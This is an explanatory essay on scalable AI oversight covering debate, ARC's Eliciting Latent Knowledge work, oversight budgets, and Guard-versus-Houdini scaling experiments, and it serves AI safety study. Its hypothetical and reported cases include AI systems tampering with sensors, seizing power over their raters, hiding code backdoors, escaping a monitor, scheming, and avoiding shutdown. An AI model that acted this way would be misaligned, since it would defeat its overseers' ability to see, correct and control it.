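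A judge can also check answers to problems beyond NP without a second debater, if the rules let the judge ask random questions and accept a tiny chance of error. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that under these rules, one adviser with unlimited computing power can convince a judge of any true answer in PSPACE. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies a related idea to one model and one user, who accepts an answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim.

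In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied how little of a debate the judge has to read. In their method, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one he considers wrong. If the computation is a circuit of about a million logic gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and three more to check its two inputs and its output. They proved that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge reads need only grow with the logarithm of the question's length. The method relies on Bob to find the error, which in the circuit example means searching a transcript of about a million entries.

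People fall short of the ideal judge because they tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and they may have to judge steps that use concepts they don't understand. Systematic errors are especially risky because a dishonest debater could learn to exploit them, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) notes, citing earlier work. Irving and colleagues also found no good protocol for random processes, where Alice could choose a plausible outcome at every step and still reach an extremely improbable result.

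Real debaters may also be unable to find the error in an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument made of many plausible steps, but later protocols, such as the one in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), work with debaters who have limited time. A full debate is not always worth running. In tests on code and logic tasks, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that a single independent critique gave most of the benefit.

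### Certifying an answer and learning to give it

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that the PSPACE result only shows which answers ideal debaters could certify to a judge. Because debate is meant to train models, they argue that the relevant measure is which answers debaters can learn to give from the judge's verdicts. The PSPACE result assumes that the debaters already know how the judge decides, and debaters with that knowledge and unlimited computing power could work out every right answer without training.

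They add that an AI system's advantage over people probably comes less from raw computation than from what it has learned about the world. No physical computer is likely to solve the hardest cases of NP problems efficiently, let alone the hardest cases of PSPACE problems. AlphaFold, for example, which predicts the shapes of proteins, probably succeeds because it has learned which cases occur in nature.

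Lechner and colleagues model training as a series of rounds, each with a new question. One debater, the Proposer, answers the question, the other, the Responder, argues against that answer, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know a set of rules that the judge might be using, but not which one the judge uses, and they never see the correct answer. The researchers count how often the Proposer's answer is wrong.

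Their first result concerns the debaters' goals. In one example, the Proposer gives one of two answers and supports it with one of two arguments. With one argument, the judge returns the truth whatever the Responder says, and with the other, the judge follows the Responder. If the Responder always agrees with the Proposer, a wrong answer backed by the second argument wins every time, and the Proposer never learns to change it. This happens with probability one quarter, so the expected number of wrong answers over 1,000 rounds is at least 250. A Responder that always objects reduces that number to at most 1.5.

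A Responder that always agrees counts as optimal under the usual definition because it loses to the strongest Proposer whatever it does. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose minimising regret, which ignores losses that no reply could have prevented. The example is a better argument against the usual definition than against debate in practice, since a Responder trained to win would probably soon learn to object.

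Lechner and colleagues showed that competing to persuade can keep debaters from giving the right answer. They constructed a set of possible judges who agree on the right answer to every question except one. The debaters do not know which arguments will persuade the real judge. Opposed debaters can then give wrong answers in half of all rounds, even when both minimise regret, while debaters who cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake.

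Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore cooperating debaters. But their cooperating debaters share the goal of making as few mistakes as possible, and developers of advanced AI can't assume their systems will share that goal. Debate makes the systems compete because helping the judge might not be their goal. The proof shows that competition has drawbacks in some cases, but it doesn't show that cooperation would be safe.

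They also proved that wrong verdicts from the judge can cause a disproportionate number of mistakes by the debaters. For a set of possible judges, let *d* be the number of mistakes that the best cooperating debaters make in the worst case when every verdict is correct. If *k* verdicts are wrong, then for some sets the number of mistakes must grow in proportion to *k* × *d*. The error rate in a debate may stay well above the share of wrong verdicts however long training lasts, whereas in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answer after each round, it can approach the share of wrong labels. These are worst-case results, and nobody knows how large *d* would be for human judges and real questions.

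Given this criticism, the PSPACE theorem supports the claim that a weak judge need not limit what debate can reward correctly, but not the claim that training will find the behaviour that earns the reward. Irving and colleagues raised part of this problem themselves, worrying that two honest debaters might forget how to expose lies and that one could then lie and win for a while.

### Using what the model knows

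Debate partly overlaps with ELK because it uses a model's knowledge to expose weaknesses in the model's own answers. When Alice and Bob are copies of one model, Bob is likely to know about any weakness Alice knows of in her answer, and he wins by revealing it. The judge doesn't have to suspect the weakness or know what to ask.

Irving and colleagues suggest strengthening this by letting each debater see the other's activations (the internal numbers a model computes as it works) from earlier turns. They expect this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. There is also some evidence that models argue more persuasively for positions they believe (*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, 2025), which helps the judge when those beliefs are true.

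Debate doesn't elicit a model's knowledge when the model can't put that knowledge into an argument the judge can check. Suppose someone has tampered with a camera, and the only trace is a pattern in the sensor data that no person can interpret. Both copies of the model in the debate may recognise the pattern, but a copy that mentions it has no evidence the judge can check. Training rewards the copies for winning the debate, so it gives neither a reason to report the tampering.

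## The case for eliciting what the model itself knows

If the judge in a debate could trust the model's answer about whether the camera shows what is really in the room, they would not need to interpret the pattern in the sensor data. A trustworthy "no" is enough reason to reject a plan, even if nobody understands how the tampering worked.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (December 2021), Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy looked for a way to get such answers. They argued that debate and amplification would not solve this problem even if they otherwise worked. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

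### The SmartVault

ARC's example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with a large array of sensors and actuators, the devices that act on the room. People can watch the room through a camera, but they can't coordinate the actuators well enough to stop a sophisticated robbery. They therefore build an AI system to do it, which works as follows:

1. A model called the predictor receives the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. It predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions.
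2. People watch predicted videos and judge how good each outcome looks.
3. Another model learns to predict these judgements.
4. A search procedure tries many sequences of actions and picks one whose predicted video should get a high rating.

People can fully follow some of these plans, but others combine the actuators in ways nobody can follow, so people can judge them only by the video. If the video ends with the diamond on its pedestal, the plan gets a high rating, even if a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake. In the version in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The system may be able to stop him, but it gets the same reward for a plan that lets him succeed.

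Extra cameras that watch one another would help, and ARC thought it sensible to install them. But any given set of sensors may not be enough against a more capable system, and it is uncomfortable to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system. Sending a person to look has the same weakness, because in the worst case the system could incapacitate the visitor and fake the visitor's report.

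The predictor, however, must have computed what happens. If it correctly predicts that the camera will go on showing a diamond because a thief has covered the lens, its calculation must account for the thief's action. Latent knowledge is information like this, which the model uses but the overseer can't see. ARC offered no formal definition of knowledge and relied on informal signs. One strong sign is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks a fact and that this improves the model's predictions.

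To get at this knowledge, developers would add a reporter, a part of the model that draws on the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it on cases in which a weak AI operates the vault and people can see everything, including clumsy attempts at tampering. They hope the reporter will still answer honestly in cases that people can't check.

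### Two reporters with the same answers

To examine this hope, ARC assumed that the predictor and the people who train the reporter both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram in which each node stands for a fact about the world and arrows show which facts depend on which others. It also gives the probability of each fact given the facts it depends on, and together these probabilities determine how likely any combination of facts is.

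The predictor fixes the nodes for the first part of the video and the planned actions, then calculates probabilities for everything else, including the rest of the video. A person sees the actions and the whole video and uses a different net to infer what happened in the room. Real minds and models are much messier, but ARC saw no reason an honest reporter would be impossible in this simple case, so a good training method ought to work there too.

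The two nets may describe the same diamond quite differently. The predictor might have a node for every point in space that records what is there, while a person has one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". A reporter can answer questions in two ways:

- **The direct translator** looks up where the predictor has placed the diamond and converts the coordinates into one of the person's options.
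- **The human simulator** takes only the actions and the video, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

Suppose that, for plans they can't follow, people think the diamond stays put 95% of the time, a thief visibly takes it 4.9% of the time, and a thief takes it and fakes the footage 0.1% of the time. If the video shows a diamond, they should believe it is there with probability 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.001), or about 99.9%, and the human simulator gives this figure. If the predictor has inferred that the plan swaps the diamond for a fake, its own probability that the diamond is still there might be 2%, and the direct translator reports that figure.

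On the plans used in training, people understand what happened, so the two reporters agree:

| Plan | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple plan that protects the diamond (in training) | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft that people notice (in training) | No | No |
| Theft that no person could detect (after training) | No | Yes |

Both reporters get full marks in training, so we have no reason based on those marks to expect training to produce one rather than the other. If it produces the human simulator, the search for plans will again favour tampering that fools people.

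Mistakes in the labels make matters worse. If people mislabel 10 of 10,000 training cases, the human simulator copies the mistakes and matches every label, while the direct translator answers correctly and is marked wrong on 10. ARC expected that developers could deal with this by penalising only answers that a person confidently judges to be wrong, having an AI critic point out how a label might be mistaken, and rechecking the few labels that have an unusually large effect on the reporter. ARC concentrated on the harder case, in which the labels are perfect and the two reporters still tie.

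### Builder and breaker

ARC looked for a solution by playing a game on paper between a builder, who proposes training methods, and a breaker, who tries to show how they could fail. A round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter.
2. The breaker describes a possible case, including how the predictor works inside and how people label the data.
3. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that case.
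4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the case is inconsistent or that training would avoid the bad reporter. If the argument succeeds, the breaker needs a new case. If it fails, the builder needs a new method.

The breaker wins only if the model understands the question and gives a plainly wrong answer despite knowing better. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a fair test. Replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years isn't, because people could disagree about whether it is still the same diamond. ARC wanted honest answers to "straightforward" questions, meaning those whose right answer is unambiguous and known to the model. It also paid prizes for outside proposals.

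ARC rejects a method if there is one plausible way it could fail, however unlikely. It adopted this worst-case standard because a method that relies on AI being unable to outsmart people could stop working soon after AI reaches human level, with little warning and little time to find another. The standard also lets researchers test many ideas on paper in the time it would take to run one experiment. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

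A solution must also let the model do its original job about as well and as fast as it would without the reporter, and add only a little compute to training. If training a predictor costs $1 billion, a developer might pay another $50 million for honest answers but is much less likely to pay another $10 billion, particularly if a rival doesn't. ARC worried that if a solution cost too much, someone would deploy the cheaper, riskier system.

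### Better labels

The human simulator succeeds in training because each label records what a person concluded from the video and the actions. If people could correctly label cases that would fool an ordinary observer, the human simulator would get some of them wrong, and training could favour the honest reporter. ARC considered three ways to label such cases, each meant to fix the failure of the previous one.

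A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label whether the diamond is still there. Suppose a person could think of 100 software flaws to exploit in the camera. The operator thinks of three and exploits one. An observer checks three others, finds nothing, and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator knows that it is gone and labels it as gone. An observer who checks three flaws at random will miss the exploited one 97% of the time, and a reporter that imitates the observer will be marked wrong whenever the observer misses it.

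But a reporter can still reason with human concepts better than the observer does. It can check for all 100 flaws, find that the plan used number 9 and give the operator's answer. It goes wrong only when the predictor has missed the tampering, and then the direct translator goes wrong too, so the labels still don't distinguish the two reporters. After training, the vault's AI may find an attack based on a property of transistors that people don't know about, which corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. The reporter won't find this attack by searching through human concepts, so it will answer that the diamond is safe.

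To close that gap, people could try to learn what the predictor knows by "doing science", ARC's term for all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding, from reading and argument to experiments. AI assistants could greatly speed this up, and debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling are proposals for training assistants that people can trust. ARC assumed nearly everything that supporters of these proposals hope for, namely that the assistants would do science and honestly describe the results as well as their abilities and the available resources allowed. With their help, an operator could carry out and correctly label attacks that no unaided person would understand.

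ARC's counterexample to this method is that science may need more compute than gradient descent to acquire the same knowledge. Gradient descent keeps any adjustment that improves the predictor's score, whether or not it makes sense to anyone, while science has to proceed by changes that people understand. ARC thought it very plausible, for example, that a future version of AlphaFold would take much less compute to train than a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

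If the budget runs out before the assistants have passed on everything the predictor has learned, a reporter that reasons as well as the best-informed people will answer every training question correctly but miss an attack that uses the rest of the predictor's knowledge. ARC didn't prove that people's knowledge must fall short of the predictor's in this way. It accepted that someone might show that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can, which would undermine the counterexample.

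If gradient descent learns more efficiently, people might use it to improve their own beliefs. In a speculative method called imitative generalisation, developers search over changes to people's beliefs. For each change, a model estimates what people with AI assistants would predict if they adopted it. The developers score each change on how good those predictions are, subtract a penalty if people find the change implausible, and keep the one with the highest score. Ideally this would teach people how transistors behave without changing their idea of a diamond.

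The net that predicts best might have no node for diamonds or robbers. Or it might keep the old nodes but change what they mean, which is worse if nobody notices. People who adopted such a net could predict the video very well but would have no clear way to use it to label anything beyond what the camera shows. ARC called this an ontology mismatch, meaning that the model's concepts don't correspond in any simple way to human ones.

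The usual example of a mismatch between human and AI concepts is a person who thinks in terms of solid objects and an AI that thinks in terms of atoms. ARC considered such a tidy mismatch unlikely. An AI might also predict society from large-scale patterns without representing what individual people believe or want. ARC worried most about messy mismatches, in which people would not recognise the model's units of thought as concepts at all. It noted that researchers could recognise some structures inside the large language models of the time but couldn't make sense of much of the rest.

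People might still come to understand such a net once they had it. ARC compares this to receiving the code of a simulation we live in, along with a computer to run it and a video of ourselves inside. Discovering the rules from within might take tens of thousands of years, but matching parts of the code to familiar things might take only a few years. People would still face the original problem of telling the true match from one that merely reproduces what they already expect to see.

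### How much depends on the worst case

ARC concluded that better labels are not enough in the worst case, even if debate and amplification work perfectly. Training also has to favour the direct translator in some other way, such as by penalising reporters that behave like human simulators.

Recursive oversight may still work, but this conclusion means it isn't guaranteed to. For it to fail in the way the AlphaFold example suggests, the model must learn something that assisted people can't learn with a practical amount of resources. A plan that fools the sensors must also use that knowledge, and training must have produced a human simulator. ARC argued that these things could happen, and a breaker only has to show that failure is possible.

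The argument depends heavily on the limit on compute. Without it, the assistants could keep doing science until people understood everything relevant that the predictor had learned, if that was possible at all. Ontology mismatch would also matter less, because people wouldn't have to adopt a net before they understood it. Developers who were willing, or forced by a regulator, to spend several times as much on a system could probably rely on recursive oversight for longer. But some of the model's knowledge might still be impossible to explain to humans, however much the developers spent.

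The argument is also stronger for some kinds of knowledge than others. If a system solves a problem by reasoning in words, an assistant can often explain that reasoning to the overseer. A skill closer to perception, like predicting a protein's shape, may involve no such reasoning. Saunders and colleagues found a gap between the flaws their models recognised in summaries and the flaws the models stated. That gap is little evidence about knowledge that people could never acquire, because people could judge the summaries for themselves.

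ARC was less strict about what it would do if it had to make a powerful AI safe with little preparation. It said it would push debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling as far as possible to improve human understanding, and it thought these methods might catch many bad reporters, especially on deliberately tricky cases. It would also train many different reporters and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A reporter whose answer differs from what a person would have said is unlikely to be a human simulator, so even a single warning deserves attention. This reasoning fails if developers train any of the reporters to raise alarms or to disagree for the sake of variety.

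ARC thought these measures could plausibly work in simple cases like the SmartVault. It expected them to fail in models large enough to run their own learning or planning processes, since those processes may hold latent knowledge too.

Optimists about AI safety seemed to ARC to rely on one of two hopes. One is that reporters trained on easy questions will turn out to be honest on hard ones. The other is that developers can use debate or similar methods to oversee weaker systems, which then help solve the problem for stronger ones. ARC had spoken to nobody who would be content to leave ELK unsolved if it proved to be a real problem. If it were real and remained unsolved, people could watch their AI systems build a factory and be unable to find out whether it was making weapons to use against them.

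### Giving the facts to an assisted overseer

Although ARC criticised recursive oversight, its own plan relied on it. An overseer with an honest reporter can find out whether the diamond is in the room, but still has to decide which questions to ask and how to interpret the answers.

ARC illustrated how the methods could fit together with a deliberately silly example. A system makes cakes and receives a score from 1 to 10 for how delicious they are. Once it is capable enough, it seizes power and forces people to give every cake a 10. To get the system's skill without its goal, developers would take four steps:

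1. They would use imitative generalisation and amplification to search for instructions with which an assisted person could make equally delicious cakes. The best instructions may amount to running a simulation that nobody understands.
2. They would use ELK to translate that simulation into facts people care about, such as whether anyone is alive.
3. The assisted person would use these facts to score predicted futures, giving weight to people's safety and to keeping options open.
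4. Developers would train a reward model on the scores and use it to train a new system.

ARC believed much of the plan's difficulty lay in the second step. Success would solve outer alignment but leave inner alignment as a problem, although ARC expected similar techniques to help there.

Debate could draw on ELK in the same way. When two debaters disagree about what a plan will lead to, each could question the model through the reporter and cite the answers. The judge would have to trust the reporter but would not have to follow the model's reasoning. A debater who mentions the pattern in the sensor data could then use the reporter's answers as evidence.

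### Narrow questions

ARC sought only what it called narrow elicitation, which covers questions that people already understand and whose answers would be clear to anyone who knew what had happened. The reporter didn't have to explain new concepts or settle difficult moral questions.

The reason things look normal matters. A video may show healthy people because they are living ordinary lives. The camera might also be pointing at a moving picture, the people might be actors or machines, or tiny computers might control some of their neurons. In these other cases, someone has to work to make things look normal. The reporter has to distinguish the ordinary explanation from all the others, but it doesn't have to describe what happened instead. ARC would accept "by chance" or "for reasons you wouldn't understand" as an explanation.

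The requirement depends on what people already believe about the cause. If someone picks 7 when asked for a random number from 1 to 10, people expect no explanation beyond chance. A reporter could still answer "chance" even if tiny machines in the person's brain influenced the choice. But if a machine has replaced the part of the person's brain that recalls the capital of France and supplies the answer "Paris", it would be plainly false to report that they remembered it from school.

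ARC thought narrow answers might be enough to define an acceptable goal even for a very powerful AI. Nobody can judge from such answers whether a distant future is good, so ARC proposed leaving that judgement to people who will be better placed to make it. A person compares possible versions of themselves a day from now, such as those that would result from two different actions by the AI. If one has eaten and the other has missed a meal, the person will probably prefer to leave further decisions to the one who has eaten.

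That preferred future self, H₁, chooses a further self, H₂, in the same way, and so on. The AI predicts these choices and picks the action that the last person in the sequence would most approve of. It doesn't have to know in detail what that person will value. As long as it keeps people safe and acquires resources that they can use later, it can leave the hard questions to them.

For this to work, keeping people safe must be fairly easy and compatible with acquiring resources, and people must be content to let AI systems wait while people work out what they want. Small errors could also add up over a long sequence of choices. ARC replied that people already run this risk, because their decisions today affect what kind of people they will be tomorrow.

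Subtle manipulation is harder to deal with. Suppose a person watches a ten-second advertisement, skillfully chosen by someone who wants the world full of paperclips, and five years later decides to devote their life to making paperclips. They have been safe and well fed throughout, so no narrow question reveals a problem. ARC suggested comparing many futures that look equally good from the present. If the person could have seen any of 1,000 advertisements and comes to love paperclips after only one, that preference shouldn't count as their considered view.

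The comparison requires the AI to predict what would have happened if circumstances had been different, including an opponent's choices. ARC was unsure whether an honest reporter could support this. The argument that narrow answers are enough is therefore less developed than the argument that recursive methods don't supply them.

### Facts that the model never works out

A direct translator can report only what the predictor has computed. *Is ELK enough?* describes plausible predictors for which even an honest reporter would say the diamond is in the vault, regardless of where it actually is. This happens even though the plan contains all the information needed to locate the diamond and the diamond's position is unambiguous.

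ARC's standard excludes only answers that the model knows are worse than some alternative, so ELK doesn't fail in ARC's sense when the model doesn't know any better. An AI also can't deliberately exploit a fact it doesn't know. But in the SmartVault, a procedure separate from the predictor searches for plans, and it can select one with a harmful effect that the predictor never had to represent. For example, the vault's traps might leak a poison that will reach the water supply years later. The leak doesn't affect anything on the video, so training does little to make the predictor represent it.

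Wentworth, an alignment researcher, raised a broader objection in *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022). In his view, an AI much more capable than people could do terrible harm without intending to deceive anyone, because people's reactions wouldn't matter enough for it to think about them. He compared this to a policy dispute in which he would find and persuade the one official who mattered. His opponents might organise a protest in the wrong place, which he could ignore, so an overseer who searched his thoughts for a plan to deceive the protesters would find none.

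Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on amplification, replied that people can ask the AI directly whether they will be happy with the result of an action, every five minutes if necessary. He thought that in many cases an AI would find such questions fairly easy before it was powerful enough to kill everyone as a side effect, so a wrong answer would probably be deliberate. Wentworth countered that nobody knows how to train an AI to turn a question's literal meaning into a query to its own world model. The AI might produce a plausible answer that has little to do with the facts, and people would then deceive themselves.

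That part of the objection restates the ELK problem, and Wentworth agreed that ELK addresses the right questions. But he still objects that people don't know what to ask. A plan may have effects they would hate but will never notice. Asking whether they will be happy with the outcome doesn't cover those effects, and asking the AI which questions matter works only if the overseer can tell whether it has answered well.

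In a comment on Wentworth's post, leogao distinguished three ways an AI could cause human extinction. The AI might intend it, foresee it as a side effect and not care, or fail to foresee it. ELK deals with foreseen side effects, but it can't reveal what the AI hasn't foreseen. Solving ELK could even give an AI a reason to look for plans whose lethal effects it can't foresee, if it expects people to shut it down once they learn that its plan is lethal.

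Others doubted that a very capable AI would overlook anything so important. Donald Hobson argued that human extinction would affect almost any goal, so a competent planner would have to consider it. Wentworth answered with a comparison to "lazy" data structures in programming, which calculate a value only when something needs it. Rohin Shah pointed out that people can switch off an AI that runs on computers they control, so it has to avoid many easy plans that would give it away, such as asking for more resources. To avoid them, it must either work out how people would react or have habits from earlier training that take their reactions into account. Overseers might notice either of these during training.

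Shah's reply is persuasive for a closely supervised system whose harmful plans people would resist. It is less persuasive for the poisoned water supply, where nobody resists because they don't know about the poisoning. Developers could train the predictor to forecast more than the video, including the state of the water supply, but only for effects that somebody thought to measure.

William_S, another commenter, suggested rewarding an AI for critiques that convince people they would be unhappy with an action's consequences. This would encourage the AI to search for effects that no one had asked about, which a reporter that only answers questions doesn't do. He acknowledged the usual risk that such a critic would object to good actions too. If the overseer had an honest reporter, they could ask it directly about the critic's claim to find out whether the danger was real.

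## The case for overseeing only somewhat stronger systems

ARC wanted a method that would keep working however capable AI became. Ryan Greenblatt, who analysed the transcripts of the attack on Hugging Face, doubts that debate or amplification can do this. But he is fairly optimistic about using them on AI systems of roughly human ability or somewhat above it, even if those systems are far better than people in narrower fields. He thinks researchers should design methods for that range.

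Better oversight in that range could support AI control, preventing an AI system from doing serious harm even if it tries to. It could also help people get more safety research out of AI systems, or make it less risky to leave decisions to them entirely. Greenblatt is most enthusiastic about research that assumes an AI will try to subvert its overseers, catching capable systems that exploit flaws in their scoring, and improving AI work in areas like philosophy and strategy, where people struggle to tell good answers from bad ones.

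Another researcher replied that ELK-style methods, which draw on what the strong model itself knows, might work for arbitrarily powerful models, or at least for substantially superhuman ones. They shared Greenblatt's doubts about amplification but thought some form of debate might also scale without limit, although existing forms probably won't without substantial new ideas. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing, since today's methods might already help in Greenblatt's range, while going well beyond it depends on methods that haven't been invented yet.

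### What a judgement costs

Shlegeris (2024) argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that discussions of oversight concentrate too much on AI systems whose actions nobody could understand. He grants that this case matters, but thinks the more central case is a system that takes too many actions for people to study each one closely, even though they could understand any one of them given enough time.

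Suppose an AI agent fixes a bug, runs some tests and submits the new code. A reviewer has to judge how good the fix is and whether it opens a security hole, but doesn't need to know the best possible fix. With enough time, the reviewer can study the surrounding code and read everything the agent did, but the agent may submit thousands of fixes.

If a developer has $1 million for reviews and pays reviewers $60 an hour, it can pay for one minute of review on each of a million fixes, or almost 17 hours on each of 1,000 fixes. Reviewers who have one minute per fix will miss a security hole that takes three hours to find, although they could find it with more time. Better oversight methods let a developer get more accurate reviews for the same money.

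Shlegeris expects much of the danger to come from early, very influential AI systems that aren't much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that developers would miss a dangerous action by such a system if they spent the whole project's budget on checking it, but very plausible that they would miss it with the amount they can spend on each action in practice.

It may therefore be best to train on far fewer labels (the overseer's verdicts) and put much more work into each. This works only if capable models can learn from few examples, and Shlegeris considers whether they can an extremely important open question. He compares overseers to researchers who develop jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), who can succeed but take a long time to produce each one. When labels are slow, agents may also have to wait for approval, and training works less well because feedback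 arrives late.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested the trade-off on language tasks with two possible answers. They trained Llama-3 8B (8 billion parameters) on correct labels, unreliable labels from a much smaller model, or both. Correct labels had a notional price of $1 each and unreliable ones 10 cents. With a budget of $64 or less, buying only unreliable labels worked best. A mixture did best at $256 to $512, and buying only correct labels did best from $1,024 upwards. Extra spending brought diminishing returns. On three of the tasks, raising the budget from $65 to $4,097 raised accuracy from 70% to 87%.

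Larger models needed fewer labels. On MMLU exam questions, 256 correct labels were enough to elicit most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3, but even 1,024 weren't reliably enough for the 8-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with ten labels. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, partly because OpenAI's training service differs from the one they used for Llama. The models' original training had also included similar tasks, so a few labels may have been enough to elicit the relevant abilities they already had. The results are encouraging for Shlegeris's suggestion, but they don't show that a few expensive labels can teach an agent to behave well over a long project.

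### Four oversight games

Money can make up for some difference in ability between an overseer and the system it judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as that difference grows. They had up to 14 language models play against one another, with one side as the Guard, which oversees, and the other as the Houdini, which tries to escape oversight. They used four games:

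- **Mafia:** One player is secretly the Mafia, the Houdini, and eliminates one of five villagers, the Guards, each night. Each day the surviving players talk and vote to eliminate a suspect.
- **Debate:** Two Houdinis debate for three rounds, and the Guard judges without seeing the source text.
- **Backdoor Code:** The Houdini alters a program so that it passes its usual tests but gives a wrong result on one chosen input. The Guard reads the code and decides whether it contains a backdoor.
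- **Wargames:** The Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays the company's monitor. After each side lists its actions for the month, a third model narrates what happens. After five months it decides whether the AI has escaped.

Engels and colleagues rated the models with the Elo system, which chess organisations use to predict results from past games. In each game a model received one rating as a Guard, E_G, and another as a Houdini, E_H. The Guard's chance of winning is

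1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the two ratings are equal. Its chance falls to 36% if the Houdini's rating is 100 points higher, 24% at 200 points, and 9% at 400 points.

The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In a simple counting game, the weakest models all did about equally badly. Above a certain level of general ability, more capable models played better, until they found the winning strategy and could improve no further. For the main games, the researchers fitted lines to show how much performance in each role improved with general ability.

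The gains depended heavily on the game. In Mafia, models improved in both roles, but faster as Guards. In Debate and Wargames, greater ability helped the Guards and made little difference to the Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained much more than Guards. Stronger Houdinis were more likely to produce a working backdoor, but no better at hiding one.

### Chains of overseers

A Guard that is too weak to oversee a very capable system might oversee a slightly stronger one, which could then serve as the next Guard. As with the sub-answers in amplification, every step has to succeed. If four independent steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. For the whole chain to succeed 99% of the time, each step must succeed about 99.75% of the time.

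More steps make each gap smaller, but they also add chances to fail. Whether they help depends on the Guard's "head start", which is its lead in the game's own ratings over a Houdini of equal general ability. The table shows the formula's results for a starting Guard and a final Houdini whose general ratings differ by 800 points, assuming that each point of general ability adds one point to the game rating in either role.

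| Number of steps | Each step, 400-point head start | Whole chain, 400-point head start | Whole chain, no head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% | 0.03% |

If the Guard has a head start, a chain of four does best, and longer chains lose more from the extra steps than they gain from the smaller gaps. Without a head start, the Guard is the weaker player at every step, so a single step is best. Engels and colleagues proved this for the case where ability helps both roles equally.

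They then estimated how often the best possible chain would succeed in each of their games when the final Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the first Guard's. With that gap, Chatbot Arena voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. The chain would succeed in 13.5% of cases for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The rate for Debate is 51.7%, but a judge who guesses is right half the time. Wider gaps generally lower the success rates.

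These estimates extend the fitted lines well beyond the data. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart. In the study's Backdoor Code matches, even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half the time against the weakest Guards, so the 10% estimate for that game depends heavily on the trend continuing. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, which is far behind the models developers oversee now.

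Engels and colleagues measured single steps and multiplied their success rates instead of running a whole chain. If the same circumstances cause all four steps to fail, a chain with a 90% success rate at each step could succeed 90% of the time instead of 66%. One failure could also make later ones more likely. They also didn't train any model during the games. In a real chain, the Guard has to help train the stronger system to be a trustworthy next Guard, which is harder than winning a match against it.

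The Houdinis were also following instructions. A model that can describe a plausible escape in a story might be unable to carry it out. Most of the code backdoors were simple enough to be obvious to people. In real oversight, both sides get many attempts. A monitor with an independent 10% chance of catching each backdoor would catch at least one of 20 about 88% of the time, which might be enough to get the AI shut down, though some of the other backdoors might already have done damage by then.

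The falling success rates support Greenblatt's preference for a modest gap, but they don't show how wide a gap is safe. The success rates in all of the games are also far below the reliability people expect of dangerous technology. Engels and colleagues mention the US limit for nuclear reactors, which allows less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operation.

### Safety research by AI systems

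Oversight that works only up to a point may still be enough if AI systems below that point can help find something better. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe and criticise a plan of this kind:

1. Developers build an AI agent that can run safety experiments, and they check that it isn't scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a goal of its own.
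2. Copies of the agent work with human researchers on making the next, slightly more capable agent safe. Together they estimate the probability that it isn't scheming.
3. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy the new agent, which joins the research on its own successor.
4. People hand over more of the research in each round.

In a chain of overseers, each agent can also improve the methods of oversight before the next step. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether language models could help to align themselves in this way. Anthropic had agents look for better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. It reported that the agents outperformed human researchers, though people had chosen the problem and the measure of success.

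Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think the plan could fail even if none of the agents is scheming. Experts can agree on whether the result of a "crisp" research task, such as proving a theorem, is right, but they may disagree about a "fuzzy" one, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much larger one. On the hardest fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong. Rewarding research that convinces people then favours the errors they miss, as with the hidden error message.

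Human researchers make such errors too, and in most sciences later work corrects them. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Safety researchers may not be able to correct an error in time, because they might discover it only after someone has deployed a dangerous system.

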